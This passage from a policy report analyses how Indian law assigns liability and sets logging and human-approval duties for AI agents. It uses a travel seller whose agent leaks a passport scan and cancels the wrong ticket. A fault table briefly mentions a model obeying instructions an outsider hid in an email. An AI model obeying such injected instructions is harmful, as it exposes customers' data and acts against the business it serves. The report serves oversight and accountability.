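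### Developers and deployers disagree

Mohanty calls liability the most contested issue in agent governance. Developers of frontier models told him that responsibility belongs "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the deployer. They say they see little of how customers use their models and that their contracts restrict them from looking. Deployers reply that developers design the guardrails, decide how others may use the agents, and hold the power in the relationship. Mohanty's notes cite two interviews for the developers' case and one for the deployers', so although his account records the arguments well, it is weak evidence of how many companies hold them.

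The developers are right about mistakes that depend on the deployer's business. A model developer abroad could not have known that the travel seller kept passport scans in a folder its booking agent could open. But a tendency to confuse people with the same surname is a fault in the model itself, and the developer can discover it in its own tests without reading anyone's emails. Customers have good reasons to keep their data confidential, but the developer can respect that confidentiality and still collect fault reports.

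The deployers' argument is stronger for faults in the model than for permissions the deployer grants. The travel seller itself chose to give an agent looking for hotel rooms access to its passport folder. But a small seller cannot retrain the model, and usually can't negotiate the terms on which it buys access.

One researcher told Mohanty that "the last person holding the bag should not automatically be held responsible", while the Reserve Bank's AI report says financial firms should stay liable for customers' losses. These views are compatible if the deployer pays the customer first and then recovers the money from whoever caused the fault. The second step is weak, both in India and elsewhere. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

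### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever could avoid an accident at the lowest cost, a test well known among economists who study law. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm. Applied to the travel seller's agent, the test would make a different party liable for each fault.

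| Fault | Cheapest fix | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open every passport scan | Withdraw the permission | Seller |
| The agent cancels a ticket after matching only a surname | Make the cancellation tool require a booking number and a full name | Vendor |
| The model obeys instructions that an outsider hid in an email | Train the model to resist them | Developer, though the vendor and seller can limit the damage |
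| The agent gets one broad instruction covering dozens of customers | Give it a list of bookings it may change | Seller |

The second row shows why the choice matters. Suppose the vendor has 200 customers like this seller, and the surname fault costs each ₹40,000 a year in compensation. The vendor could fix its tool once for ₹200,000, while a seller would spend ₹60,000 a year on its own check.

If the sellers bear the loss, each saves money by paying ₹40,000 in compensation instead of ₹60,000 for a check, so the fault continues and costs the 200 sellers ₹8 million a year in total. A vendor that had to bear the loss would spend ₹200,000 to fix the fault.

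Making the vendor liable does the most good when it knows much more than its customers. A standard objection, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, is that it doesn't matter where the law first places the loss, because the sellers could pay the vendor ₹1,000 each to fix the tool. But the sellers would have to know about the fault, and each of them sees a wrong cancellation every few months and puts it down to bad luck. Only the vendor can see the pattern across 200 businesses, and it has no strong reason to mention it if its customers bear the losses.

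The test is also expensive to apply. Working out who could have prevented an accident most cheaply may require logs, contracts and an expert witness, which makes no sense for a claim of ₹11,500. It seems better to let the customer claim from the seller every time, and to use the test only between the companies, where the sums are larger and the same fault recurs.

A Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas report proposes something similar for India, matching legal responsibility to the degree of control and influence each party has over the AI system at each stage. The party with the most control is usually, but not always, the one that can prevent the loss most easily. The seller controls the agent's permissions but may not know about the surname fault. The vendor knows about the fault but may have no access to the seller's account, so a rule based on control alone could let the vendor keep quiet about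 it.

The firm also describes two procedural measures from the EU. One is a right to obtain evidence from the other side, and the other is a presumption that a fault caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. These would do little for the ticket customer, whose claim is already simple, but they could substantially help the small hotel, or a seller trying to prove that the vendor's tool was to blame.

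Any such rule would have to work for long supply chains. Sethi and Barat warn in Chambers' *Agentic AI Opportunities, Risks and Evolving Legal Frameworks* that the EU's categories of "provider" and "deployer" may not fit chains with many layers. The travel example has only three companies, but a longer chain might also include a cloud host, a firm that supplies the memory system and a second agent run by the airline.

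### The Data Security Council's guide

In its October guide to liability for agents, the Data Security Council of India also rejects an either/or choice between deployers and developers. It calls that choice "legally flawed", as quoted in Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), and warns that it would paralyse business. The council spreads responsibility across the organisations that use AI, the firms that integrate it, product companies, toolmakers, cloud providers and model providers. Many of those groups belong to the industry the council represents, so it has little incentive to blame any one of them.

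According to the guide, a company that rents an agent from a vendor shares the liability with its suppliers, but a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the agent's decisions bears most of it. The guide predicts that such companies will become the "primary legal owners of both infrastructure and agent behaviour", and calls this the central paradox of using AI in business.

Even a careful company could face this paradox. Suppose the travel seller, worried about sending passport scans abroad, downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy) and runs it in its own office. Its customers' data is probably safer from foreign access, but open licences usually disclaim all warranties, and there is no vendor to share the loss when the model picks the wrong passenger. The guide may exaggerate how much the company gives up, because a hosted service's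 contract often promises very little compensation.

The guide also notes that AI enters companies by several routes, including browsers, assistants built into office software, and models that staff use directly. An employee might turn on a browser agent and let it deal with a supplier. The company could be liable for what the agent does without having chosen it, tested it or signed a contract for it. The guide's warning about unidentified exposure applies here, and the first remedy is to list the agents in use.

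The document does not specify who pays in a particular dispute, judging from the passages Business Standard quotes. Two companies could both cite it, one for the principle that everyone in the chain shares responsibility and the other for the principle that responsibility falls mainly on whoever has control.

### The securities regulator's simpler rule

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set a stricter rule in its 2025 regulations on AI output. A firm is responsible for the output of the AI tools it uses, whether it built or bought them and however small the deployment, and SEBI did not try to divide that responsibility among suppliers. The firm is also responsible for the security of investors' data.

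Suppose a client asks a broker's agent to sell some shares if the price falls below ₹900, and the agent sells them at ₹950. By letting the agent trade without review, the broker has relied on it completely, and SEBI would probably read the rule that way. The broker might argue that it never relied on the output because no employee saw it, but it would be strange for a firm to be less responsible the less it supervised.

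The rule resembles section 8(1) of the DPDP Act, which keeps a fiduciary responsible for its processors' work, but it covers all output, not just personal data. It is also easier for the client to use, because SEBI runs a complaints system and an online process for conciliation and arbitration. These let the client seek money from the broker without first working out whose software failed.

The rule is crude by Calabresi's test, because a broker may pay for a fault that only the developer could have fixed. It works reasonably well if brokers are large enough to demand better terms from their suppliers, since a big broker can refuse to renew a contract. If India applied the same rule to every business that uses an agent, the travel seller would be as liable as the broker but would lack its bargaining power.

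### How contracts and insurance move the cost

Companies mostly divide the cost among themselves through indemnities and liability caps. A vendor's indemnity might cover wrong cancellations caused by its tool. A cap limits the total the vendor has to pay, and Mondaq describes caps linked to subscription fees or annual contract value as standard.

Suppose the seller pays the vendor ₹40,000 a month, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, or ₹480,000. The agent then wrongly cancels 150 tickets at an average loss of ₹11,500, so the seller owes its customers ₹1,725,000. Even if the vendor fully indemnifies the seller for the fault, the cap limits recovery to ₹480,000, or 28%, and the seller bears the remaining ₹1,245,000.

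If a faulty update hit all 200 of the vendor's customers on the same night, the vendor would owe ₹96 million with the cap and ₹345 million without it. Either amount would bankrupt a small software company, and an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth very little. The seller should therefore consider the vendor's finances and insurance as well as how much the vendor promises to pay.

Caps also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent harm, because once its liability reaches the cap, further harm costs it nothing under the contract. An unlimited indemnity weakens the seller's incentive instead, because a seller that expects to recover all its losses has less reason to restrict the agent's permissions. A sensible contract would follow the table of faults above. The vendor would cover losses from failures of its tools, the seller would cover losses from the permissions it grants, and both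 would sign a list of those permissions to avoid later disputes. Contracts for online services often set a higher cap for data breaches, and the seller could ask for a higher cap for wrong cancellations too.

Insurance spreads the cost more widely. An insurer collects premiums from many businesses and pays the few that have an accident, which works well when accidents are unrelated, such as fires at different sellers. But agents that run on the same model can all fail in the same week, which may help explain why insurers want to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. A seller should check its policy for such an exclusion before it gives an agent permission to cancel anything. Where cover is available, an insurer can also act as a kind of private regulator, for example by charging less if the agent can't cancel more than ten tickets an hour.

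None of these arrangements changes the seller's obligations under the DPDP Act, because section 8(1) applies regardless of the contract. Mondaq advises companies to cover regulatory penalties in their indemnities, but warns that regulators may ignore those indemnities when deciding who is liable. A court might also refuse to enforce the indemnity if the seller had broken the law deliberately, since Indian courts do not enforce agreements against public policy. An insurer could raise the same objection.

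The customers are not parties to the indemnity either, so they can claim the full ₹11,500 from the seller even if the vendor never reimburses the seller. The seller cannot make them wait until its dispute with the vendor is resolved.

A small seller may benefit more from prompt warnings about faults than from a larger indemnity. The contract could require the vendor to tell the seller within a day of finding a fault in another customer's agent. The seller could then switch off the cancellation tool before the fault reached its own customers. Reporting would cost the vendor almost nothing, but it may still resist because each report would also be evidence of what it knew and when.

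## Whether the rules encourage keeping logs

Indian law already requires nearly every company to keep system logs for 180 days. From May 2027, it will also require companies to keep a year of records showing what they did with personal data. These duties exist mainly to catch intruders and help government investigators, so a company can comply with them and still be unable to explain why its AI agent cancelled the wrong ticket.

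### What companies must keep

| Duty | Who must comply | What they keep | For how long | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Rules 2021, Rule 3(1)(g) | Intermediaries | Content they removed and related records | 180 days, or longer if a court or agency asks | February 2021 |
| IT Rules 2021, Rule 3(1)(h) | Intermediaries | Users' registration details | 180 days after the account closes | February 2021 |
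| CERT-In directions, clause (iv) | Companies, service providers, intermediaries, data centres, government bodies | Logs of all their systems | Rolling 180 days | June 2022 |
| DPDP Rules, First Schedule | Consent managers | Consents, notices and data sharing | At least seven years | November 2026 |
| DPDP Rules, Rule 6 | Data Fiduciaries | Logs of access to personal data | One year | May 2027 |
| DPDP Rules, Rule 8(3) | Data Fiduciaries | Personal data, traffic data and other logs of the processing | At least one year, then erase | May 2027 |

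The broadest of these duties comes from the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In (2022), which told companies to "mandatorily enable logs of all their ICT systems" (information and communication technology) and to store them securely in India. The directions took effect on 27 June 2022, according to the law firm Linklaters, so they already cover the travel seller. CERT-In can demand the logs, and ignoring its directions is a crime under section 70B of the IT Act, punishable by up to a year in prison. The Internet Society (2022) notes that companies must also synchronise their clocks with government time servers, with some leeway for those that operate in several countries. Synchronised clocks help an investigator match the agent's cancellation request to the airline's record of it.

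The American digital rights group EFF complained that the directions are unclear about which systems they cover. Mondaq reports that companies also objected to the cost of storing everything. In later FAQs, CERT-In gave examples of covered logs, including firewall, database, mail-server and application logs, and accepted storage abroad if the company could still produce the logs. FAQs cannot amend a direction, though, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* still describes local storage as a requirement. An agent is an application, so its logs presumably count, but the directions do not specify what an application log must contain.

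The two DPDP duties will apply to every Data Fiduciary, however small. Rule 6 requires a company to be able to see who accesses personal data, through "appropriate logs, monitoring and review". SFLC.in points out that in the final text MeitY added the words "wherever applicable" to the duties on access control and processor contracts. The duty to keep logs has no such qualifier. A company with no access logs would therefore risk the Act's largest penalty.

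Rule 8(3) goes further by covering the data itself as well as the logs. In an example from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, an online bookshop must keep a customer's order details and its logs of the order, payment and delivery for a year, even if she deletes her account. The rule serves the State more than the customer, since its listed purposes are national security, functions and disclosures under other laws, and deciding which companies to designate as Significant Data Fiduciaries. A customer who wants to know what an agent did to her booking has no right under this rule to see the log.

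CERT-In addressed agents more directly on 4 November 2026, when it issued guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. The guidelines call for companies to keep audit logs for 180 days, synchronise time across all AI components, and make training data, configurations, prompts and system changes traceable, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). They also sort systems into four risk levels, based partly on how autonomously an agent makes decisions and whether a company can recover the affected data.

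The guidelines offer small firms no relief for high-risk systems, but they do not name a legal basis, a start date or a penalty, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reported. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists them separately from the agency's section 70B directions. Companies must still keep logs for 180 days because the 2022 directions require it, but the guidelines' request for traceable prompts is probably not binding.

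### What an agent's log needs

The table compares what an investigator would want to know about the night of the storm with what the seller must record.

| Entry | What it would show | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The duty manager asked for rebookings and rooms and did not mention passports | No |
| Model version and standing instructions | Which model the agent ran on, and whether the vendor had told it to attach documents | No, though CERT-In's guidelines ask for traceable prompts and configurations |
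| Data retrieved | The agent opened a passport file, and its search for a surname found two bookings | Opening the file, yes, from May 2027. The search results, not clearly |
| Tool calls | An email with an attachment, and a request to cancel a ticket | Partly, through mail and application logs |
| Permissions | The agent could open every customer's passport scan | No, though Rule 6 requires access controls |
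| Approvals | Nobody approved either step | No |
| Outcome | The hotel received the file and the airline cancelled the ticket | Probably, since the bookshop must keep its order and delivery events |

Rule 8(3) may not fill these gaps, because it requires companies to retain logs but does not clearly require them to create any. The "other logs of the processing" it covers could include prompts and search results. A seller that records the agent's every step may therefore have to store and protect those records for a year, a duty it may avoid by never recording them.

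Rule 6 does require a company to create logs, but their purpose is to detect unauthorised access. The seller had given its agent access to the passport folder, so misuse of a file there would look the same in the log as proper use. A compliant entry for either might read "booking-agent opened file 4471 at 21:14".

For the cancelled ticket, the most useful log entry is the record of the search. If the agent searched for the right booking number and the vendor's tool returned the wrong booking, the vendor is to blame. If the tool returned two bookings, clearly marked as different people's, and the model picked the wrong one, the developer has more to explain. If the duty manager typed in a list of surnames without booking numbers, the seller made the mistake much more likely. An entry containing only "ticket cancelled by booking-agent" is consistent with all of these. The seller has to compensate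 the customer in any case, but without the search results it will struggle to show who should reimburse it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text is worth keeping, though it may not give the real cause of a decision. Mohanty calls explainability an intractable problem and thinks India should focus on observability, the ability to see what an agent did, in what order, with which tools and with what result.

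Even a full record can be hard to interpret. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether language models could find the agent and the step at fault in logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, using human labels as the answer key. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Current models would very likely do better, but those logs contained the agents' exchanges, which is far more than an Indian deployer has to keep.

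Buyers may not know what their agents record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) covers thirty prominent agents, and for many of the business products, public information did not show whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Some vendors may keep good logs without advertising them, so the buyer should ask for a sample log before signing a contract.

### Reasons to keep less

Storage is cheap for a company like the travel seller. If its agent does 1,000 jobs a day with fifty steps each, and the model reads an average of 80 kilobytes of text at each step, saving all of that text produces 4 gigabytes a day, or 1,460 gigabytes a year. At ₹2 per gigabyte per month, storing that much costs about ₹35,000 a year. Saving only what changed at each step would cost a small fraction of that.

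Protecting the logs takes more work. Indian Infrastructure's *Government notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* lists data minimisation and storage limitation among the DPDP Act's principles. A log of everything the model read would contain a second copy of each passport it opened. Engineers read logs to fix faults, so the copy may be easier to reach than the original. The seller can avoid most of this risk by logging the file's reference number instead of its contents.

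Government access is another reason for caution. Rule 23 will let officials demand information from a company for the purposes listed in Rule 8(3), and they can order the company not to tell the customer if doing so might harm national security. A personal assistant's logs are more sensitive than a travel seller's, because a year of them might cover someone's health, debts and friendships. EFF raised a similar worry about the 2022 directions. Linklaters reports that the government replied that it did not intend broad surveillance, but that statement does not limit what officials may later request.

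Rule 8(3) could also prevent a careful company from limiting who holds its data. Some model developers offer contracts under which they keep no copy of a customer's prompts. But under one of the Rules' illustrations, a company must ensure that its cloud provider "also retains the data and associated logs" for at least a year. Read literally, this would bar the seller from signing such a contract with the developer. The rule itself puts the duty on the fiduciary, so the seller's own copy should be enough, but the Board has not confirmed this.

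Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to delete the record of a single mistake, because the customer can prove the cancellation with the airline's email. A court may also presume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case, and destroying a record to keep it out of court is a crime. But the legal risk grows as logs accumulate. If a year of entries showed that the agent had confused surnames fourteen times, the seller could hardly claim that the next mistake was unforeseeable.

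Yet a log is often the seller's best defence. The seller must prove consent if someone disputes it, which is why Kochar regards audit trails and consent records as a core legal risk. The Board must consider how quickly a company limited the harm, and a log entry showing that the seller switched off the agent at 22:05 is good evidence of when it acted. The seller also needs proof to recover money from the vendor. In the earlier example of 150 wrong cancellations, the contract capped recovery at ₹480,000. If a full log raised the chance of proving the vendor's fault from 30% to 80%, it would increase the seller's expected recovery by ₹240,000, about seven times the storage cost.

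The vendor has the opposite interest, and it may hold the log if it hosts the agent. The seller's contract should therefore require the vendor to send the seller a copy of each entry as the agent works. A right to request the log later is less useful, because the vendor would know by then which entries mattered.

### From the storm to the erasure date

Suppose the storm strikes on Friday 9 July 2027, two months after the main DPDP duties start.

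| Date | Event | Effect on the seller's records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2027, 9.14 pm | The agent emails the passport file | The one-year period under Rule 8(3) starts |
| 10 July, 10 am | The hotel's manager phones the seller | The seller must tell the traveller and the Board without delay, and CERT-In by 4 pm if the email counts as a data leak |
| 13 July, 10 am | The full report to the Board is due | The seller needs the logs to write it |
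| 2 August | The traveller withdraws consent and asks the seller to erase her data | The seller must stop using the data but keep it, along with the logs |
| 5 January 2028 | CERT-In's 180 days end | The seller may delete system logs that no other rule covers |
| 9 July 2028 | The year under Rule 8(3) ends | The seller must erase the file and the logs, unless a law requires it to keep them |
| 9 July 2029 | Time runs out for a consumer complaint | The logs went a year earlier |
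| 9 July 2030 | Time runs out to sue for breach of contract | The logs went two years earlier |

In August, the traveller asks the seller to erase the passport scan it has just leaked, but the law requires the seller to keep the scan for another eleven months. The seller can at least move it somewhere the agent cannot reach.

It should do this promptly, because using the file again could restart the year. If the agent opened the old scan in June 2028 while looking for something else, the seller would probably have to keep it until June 2029. MeitY cannot have meant storage alone to restart the year, even though the Act's definition of processing includes storage, because the seller could then never erase anything.

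Rule 8(3) is also unclear about customers who remain with a company. Taken literally, it requires every company to erase personal data a year after using it. But the same Rules let online retailers with at least 20 million registered users in India keep most data until a customer has been inactive for three years. So one year cannot be a general maximum for customer data. This argument is weaker for logs, because the provision setting the three-year period does not mention them.

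The bigger problem is that the seller may have to erase its logs before customers run out of time to sue. The customer whose ticket the agent cancelled has two years to file a consumer complaint and three to sue for breach of contract. Tax law requires the seller to keep the invoice for longer than that. If a customer gave consent through a consent manager, the record of that consent will be kept for at least seven years. The record of what the agent did is kept for the shortest time. It might even be erased before a Board inquiry ends, since the Board has six months to finish one and can extend it by three months at a time.

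Section 17 of the Act partly solves this problem by lifting most duties, including erasure, when a company needs to process data to enforce a legal right or claim. A seller suing its vendor clearly qualifies. A seller that keeps logs only in case a customer sues is in a weaker position, because it would be defending a claim, not enforcing one. A sensible approach is for the seller to preserve a booking's log entries as soon as it learns that something went wrong, record why it kept them, and erase the rest on schedule.

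### Linking each step to the last

A log is also poor evidence if the company that holds it could have edited it. Mohanty recommends AI Chain, a technique in which each step an agent takes produces a record cryptographically linked to the step before.

The link is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. If *rᵢ* is the record of step *i* and *H* is the function that calculates the fingerprint, then

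*hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*.

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier record. If the vendor later edits step 12 to show that the agent checked the booking number, the fingerprint for step 12 will no longer match the record. The vendor would have to recalculate that fingerprint and every later one.

The vendor could do that in a second if it controlled the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a fingerprint (hash) from that night. The vendor's software could send the seller the latest fingerprint every minute, which would take almost no space. Indian courts already use the same technique. Under the 2023 evidence law, the certificate that accompanies an electronic record must state the record's hash.

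A chain can show that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was accurate or complete to begin with. If the vendor's tool never logged the search results, the chain won't contain them.

Deleting the traveller's data from the middle of a chain would break it, so the usual solution is to keep the data elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. But a short piece of data can still be guessed from its fingerprint. An Indian passport number is one letter and seven digits, which allows at most 260 million combinations, and a computer that tried ten million a second would find the right one in under half a minute. The software should therefore add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint. When the seller later deletes both the data and the random number, nobody can work out the passport number from the fingerprint, and the chain stays intact.

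Mohanty describes the idea as still at an early stage, and no Indian rule requires it. It would be most useful when agents from several companies interact, because a regulator could then trace a failure across all of them. The companies would first have to agree on a common format, and Mohanty says standards for identifying agents and attributing their actions need more work.

### Reporting incidents

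Logs help other companies only if someone shares what they reveal. In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, Raju and Ravindran (2025) propose an independent ombudsman to run a national database of AI incidents, linked to regional and sector databases. Companies and citizens would file reports, and software would collect other cases from news articles and legal documents. The ombudsman would set procedures for gathering evidence, recording its origin, checking facts and anonymising the data.

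They would require developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems to report incidents, along with organisations that use AI in their daily work. Their definition of an incident includes malfunctions and unforeseen behaviour that harm an individual, so the travel seller would probably have to report both the passport email and the cancelled ticket. CERT-In's six-hour rule covers only cybersecurity incidents, which may not include a wrong cancellation by an agent that nobody has hacked.

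Mohanty cites this framework but wants reporting to be voluntary and non-punitive. Ravindran's own committee also favoured reporting without penalties. Voluntary reports will undercount the failures that embarrass companies most. Mandatory reports would give a fuller count, but companies would have a reason to log as little as possible if a regulator could use the reports to punish them.

American aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential safety reports. Raju and Ravindran partly separate collecting reports from punishing companies. The ombudsman would run the database, while sector regulators could fine a company or order it to decommission a system. But they also want the database to improve communication with those regulators, so a company could not be sure that its report would stay out of an enforcement case.

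## Whether the rules encourage human sign-off

No general Indian law requires a person to approve an AI agent's action before it takes effect, and the DPDP Act doesn't entitle a customer to human review of the action afterwards. The strictest Indian rules on human approval cover payments, and the payments industry is already testing ways for agents to operate with less of that approval.

### No right to a human decision

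The Act does not require human oversight or re-examination of automated decisions, although some compliance advice suggests it does. Humaineeti's guide for companies that build AI says that the Act expects "meaningful human oversight" of such decisions, and that high-stakes systems must let individuals trigger a human re-examination. The guide also says that the Data Protection Board is operational and that enforcement has begun, but the Board has no members.

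The Act's sections on individuals' rights include no general right to human review or to an explanation. In the Government of India's text, section 11 lets people see a summary of their data and learn which companies received it. Section 12 covers correction and erasure, section 13 covers complaints, and section 14 lets people nominate someone to exercise these rights if they die or lose capacity. King Stubb & Kasiva also finds no general right to review or explanation, though it suggests that companies consider offering human review when the stakes are high.

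The guide's wording resembles Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

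At least one Indian company has lost a case under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021 an Amsterdam court found that the ride-hailing firm Ola had made solely automated decisions when its system deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it flagged as invalid. The DPDP Act gives Ola's drivers in India no equivalent right against solely automated decisions.

Article 22 would not have prevented the ticket's cancellation, though. The customer could argue that losing a seat was a significant effect, and a person at the travel seller would then have to reconsider, probably after the plane had left. If India copied the European rule word for word, customers could appeal a cancellation, but no one would have to approve it before the agent sent it to the airline.

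The Indian right to complain is even weaker. A company must have an effective way to handle complaints and, under Rule 14, must respond within 90 days. It must also publish the contact details of a "person" who can answer questions, but the Act's definition of a person includes companies. Only companies that the government designates as Significant Data Fiduciaries, which have extra duties, must name an individual as the point of contact, their data protection officer. Read literally, these requirements would let the travel seller's AI agent answer complaints about itself.

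The right to correction may sometimes lead to a human review. Suppose a state government's agent stops a woman's rice ration over a mistaken match like the one in Telangana. If she can have the record corrected, an official will probably look at her case. But section 12 covers only data that she volunteered or consented to have processed, and section 7(b) lets the State use certain official databases for benefits without her consent. Section 17(4) seems to imply that people can demand corrections when the State makes decisions about them, so she could argue that she has this right anyway. Even if she succeeds, the Act requires the State only to correct the record, not to reconsider her ration.

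### The duty to use accurate data

The accuracy duty in section 8(3) puts some indirect pressure on companies to check an agent's work. It covers the data used to make a decision about someone, but not the decision itself. A company can often comply more reliably by using software than by using a clerk, for instance software that rejects any match based on a surname alone.

An agent also creates data as it works. It might misread an email, write "passenger asked to cancel" in its notes, and rely on that note two steps later. The note is personal data, and the seller is likely to use it for a decision that affects the passenger, so section 8(3) should apply to it. If the seller wants a person to check anything, the note is a good choice, because comparing it with the email takes a few seconds and the agent has not yet cancelled the ticket.

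Section 17(3) lets the government remove even this pressure by exempting classes of companies, including start-ups, from the accuracy duty, based on the volume and nature of the data they process. A start-up whose agent screens job applicants might process little enough data to qualify, even though its decisions matter a great deal to each applicant.

### Yearly checks for the largest companies

Rule 13 goes further, but only for Significant Data Fiduciaries, which must carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every twelve months. Whoever carries these out must report the significant observations to the Board. The fiduciary must also use due diligence to verify that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to put individuals' rights at risk.

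The algorithm check covers software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. If a large travel platform ran an agent, the rule would cover emailing a passport, which transmits data, and cancelling a booking, which modifies a record. The rule applies less clearly to an agent that only reads a file and recommends refusing a loan, because the list does not mention using data or making decisions. A regulator could argue that the rule still applies because the agent stores its recommendation.

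It is also unclear which rights the rule protects. If it covers only the four sections on individuals' rights, an agent that cancels the wrong ticket poses little risk to any of them. If it also covers the broader right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017, the passport email clearly puts that right at risk, but the lost seat still might not. King Stubb & Kasiva warns against treating Rule 13 as a general requirement to test every AI system for fairness.

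None of these provisions requires a person to approve an agent's actions. They might still encourage approval, because a company has to explain to an assessor how it manages risk, and it can easily answer that a member of staff approves every email containing an identity document. A good assessor would ask how often staff refuse, because if they approved 40,000 emails in a year and refused none, either the agent performs very well or nobody is reading the emails.

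The government had not designated any Significant Data Fiduciaries by September 2026, when Chauhan (2026) advised companies in *DPDP Act And AI* to assess their chances of designation before the notifications came out. The section that allows designation does not take effect until May 2027. Mondaq reports that MeitY has proposed an earlier date, but Chauhan still gave May 2027 as the start of the main duties. A company designated on the first possible day would have until May 2028 to complete its first assessment and audit.

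India Briefing reports that the government's 2026 Removal of Difficulties Order also clarifies audit obligations. The Act mentions both a "data audit" by an independent auditor and a "periodic audit", so a company planning its first audit should read the Order alongside Rule 13. But the Order cannot create a right to human review, because Section 43, under which it was issued, allows only provisions that are consistent with the Act and help put it into effect.

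### Payments, loans and courts

Payment rules come closest to a legal requirement for sign-off. In September 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued binding directions that require two factors of authentication for digital payments, such as a PIN and a one-time code. At least one factor must be unique to the transaction unless the customer presents a card in person, according to Fox Mandal's *RBI Issues Directions for Authentication Mechanisms*. Payment companies had until 1 April 2026 to comply. A bank must fully compensate customers for losses caused by its failure to comply, according to Kamal's *RBI issues new rules for authentication of digital payments*.

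Saraf and Partners' *RBI issues the Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* defines authentication as confirming the credentials of the customer who originates the payment instruction. This establishes who is paying but not whether the purchase is sensible, so a customer who enters a code for the wrong hotel still passes every check. However, customers have to stop to enter the code and usually see the amount and the recipient, so they catch some mistakes that authentication was not designed to catch.

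An agent is less useful if it has to stop for a code at every purchase. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT. The pilot used a UPI feature that sets money aside for a particular merchant, and the online grocer Bigbasket was among the first participants, according to Onmanorama (2025). The partners also planned to study how agents could "autonomously complete transactions", according to their joint statement in Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*.

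Razorpay has described two levels of human control. In one, the agent finds the ingredients for a Thai curry, shows the user the options and orders them after a single confirmation, and the user can revoke its permission at any time. In the other, users authorise an agent in advance to choose and buy things within a spending limit, which Razorpay says "removes the need for constant human authentication".

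A budget can protect a customer better than a series of approvals. If someone sets aside ₹3,000 for one grocer, the agent can waste at most ₹3,000 on groceries, however tired or distracted the customer is. A budget wouldn't work as well for the cancelled ticket, because the agent's mistake cost someone else money. The seller could limit the number of cancellations per hour, but the first one could still be wrong.

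Lenders have guidance but no equivalent rule. In its August 2025 report on AI, the Reserve Bank committee recommends that financial firms have strong governance before they let AI act independently in financial decisions, with human oversight especially for medium- and high-risk uses. Humaineeti notes that the committee also recommends that their boards approve an AI policy. Since these are recommendations, a lender can let an agent refuse loans without a person's approval unless another rule prevents it.

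Courts have stricter rules. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 forbids the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. The Supreme Court's draft rules of June 2026 on AI in courts would also leave decisions to people. Requiring a human decision adds less work for a court than it would for a travel seller, because a judge already has to read the file, hear both sides and give reasons, while the seller would have to hire someone to approve cancellations.

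The IT Rules encourage human review in some ways and discourage it in others. As notified in 2021, Rule 4(4) required large platforms to have "appropriate human oversight" of their automated filters, including periodic reviews of how the filters perform, but it did not require a person to approve each removal. The three-hour takedown deadline now gives a platform a good reason to remove content first and have a person review it later.

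### Do people catch the errors?

People often accept bad advice from a computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

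A clerk checking a booking has an easier task than a doctor making a diagnosis, because the right answer is usually in the customer's file. But the clerk has much less time and probably much less training. The trial was small and used written cases, so its 12-point gap doesn't reliably predict how many wrong cancellations a clerk would miss. But the trial suggests that telling reviewers to be sceptical isn't enough.

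The design of the approval screen matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling exercise. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. An approval screen creates the same problem if "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form.

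Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If approving bookings works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of the agent's errors as the agent improves. Airport security deals with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners see. The travel seller could add a few deliberately wrong cancellations to the queue each day and count how many its staff reject.

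Software developers have had the most practice at approving agents' requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because 93% of the requests may have been harmless. To judge the users' decisions, one would need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved.

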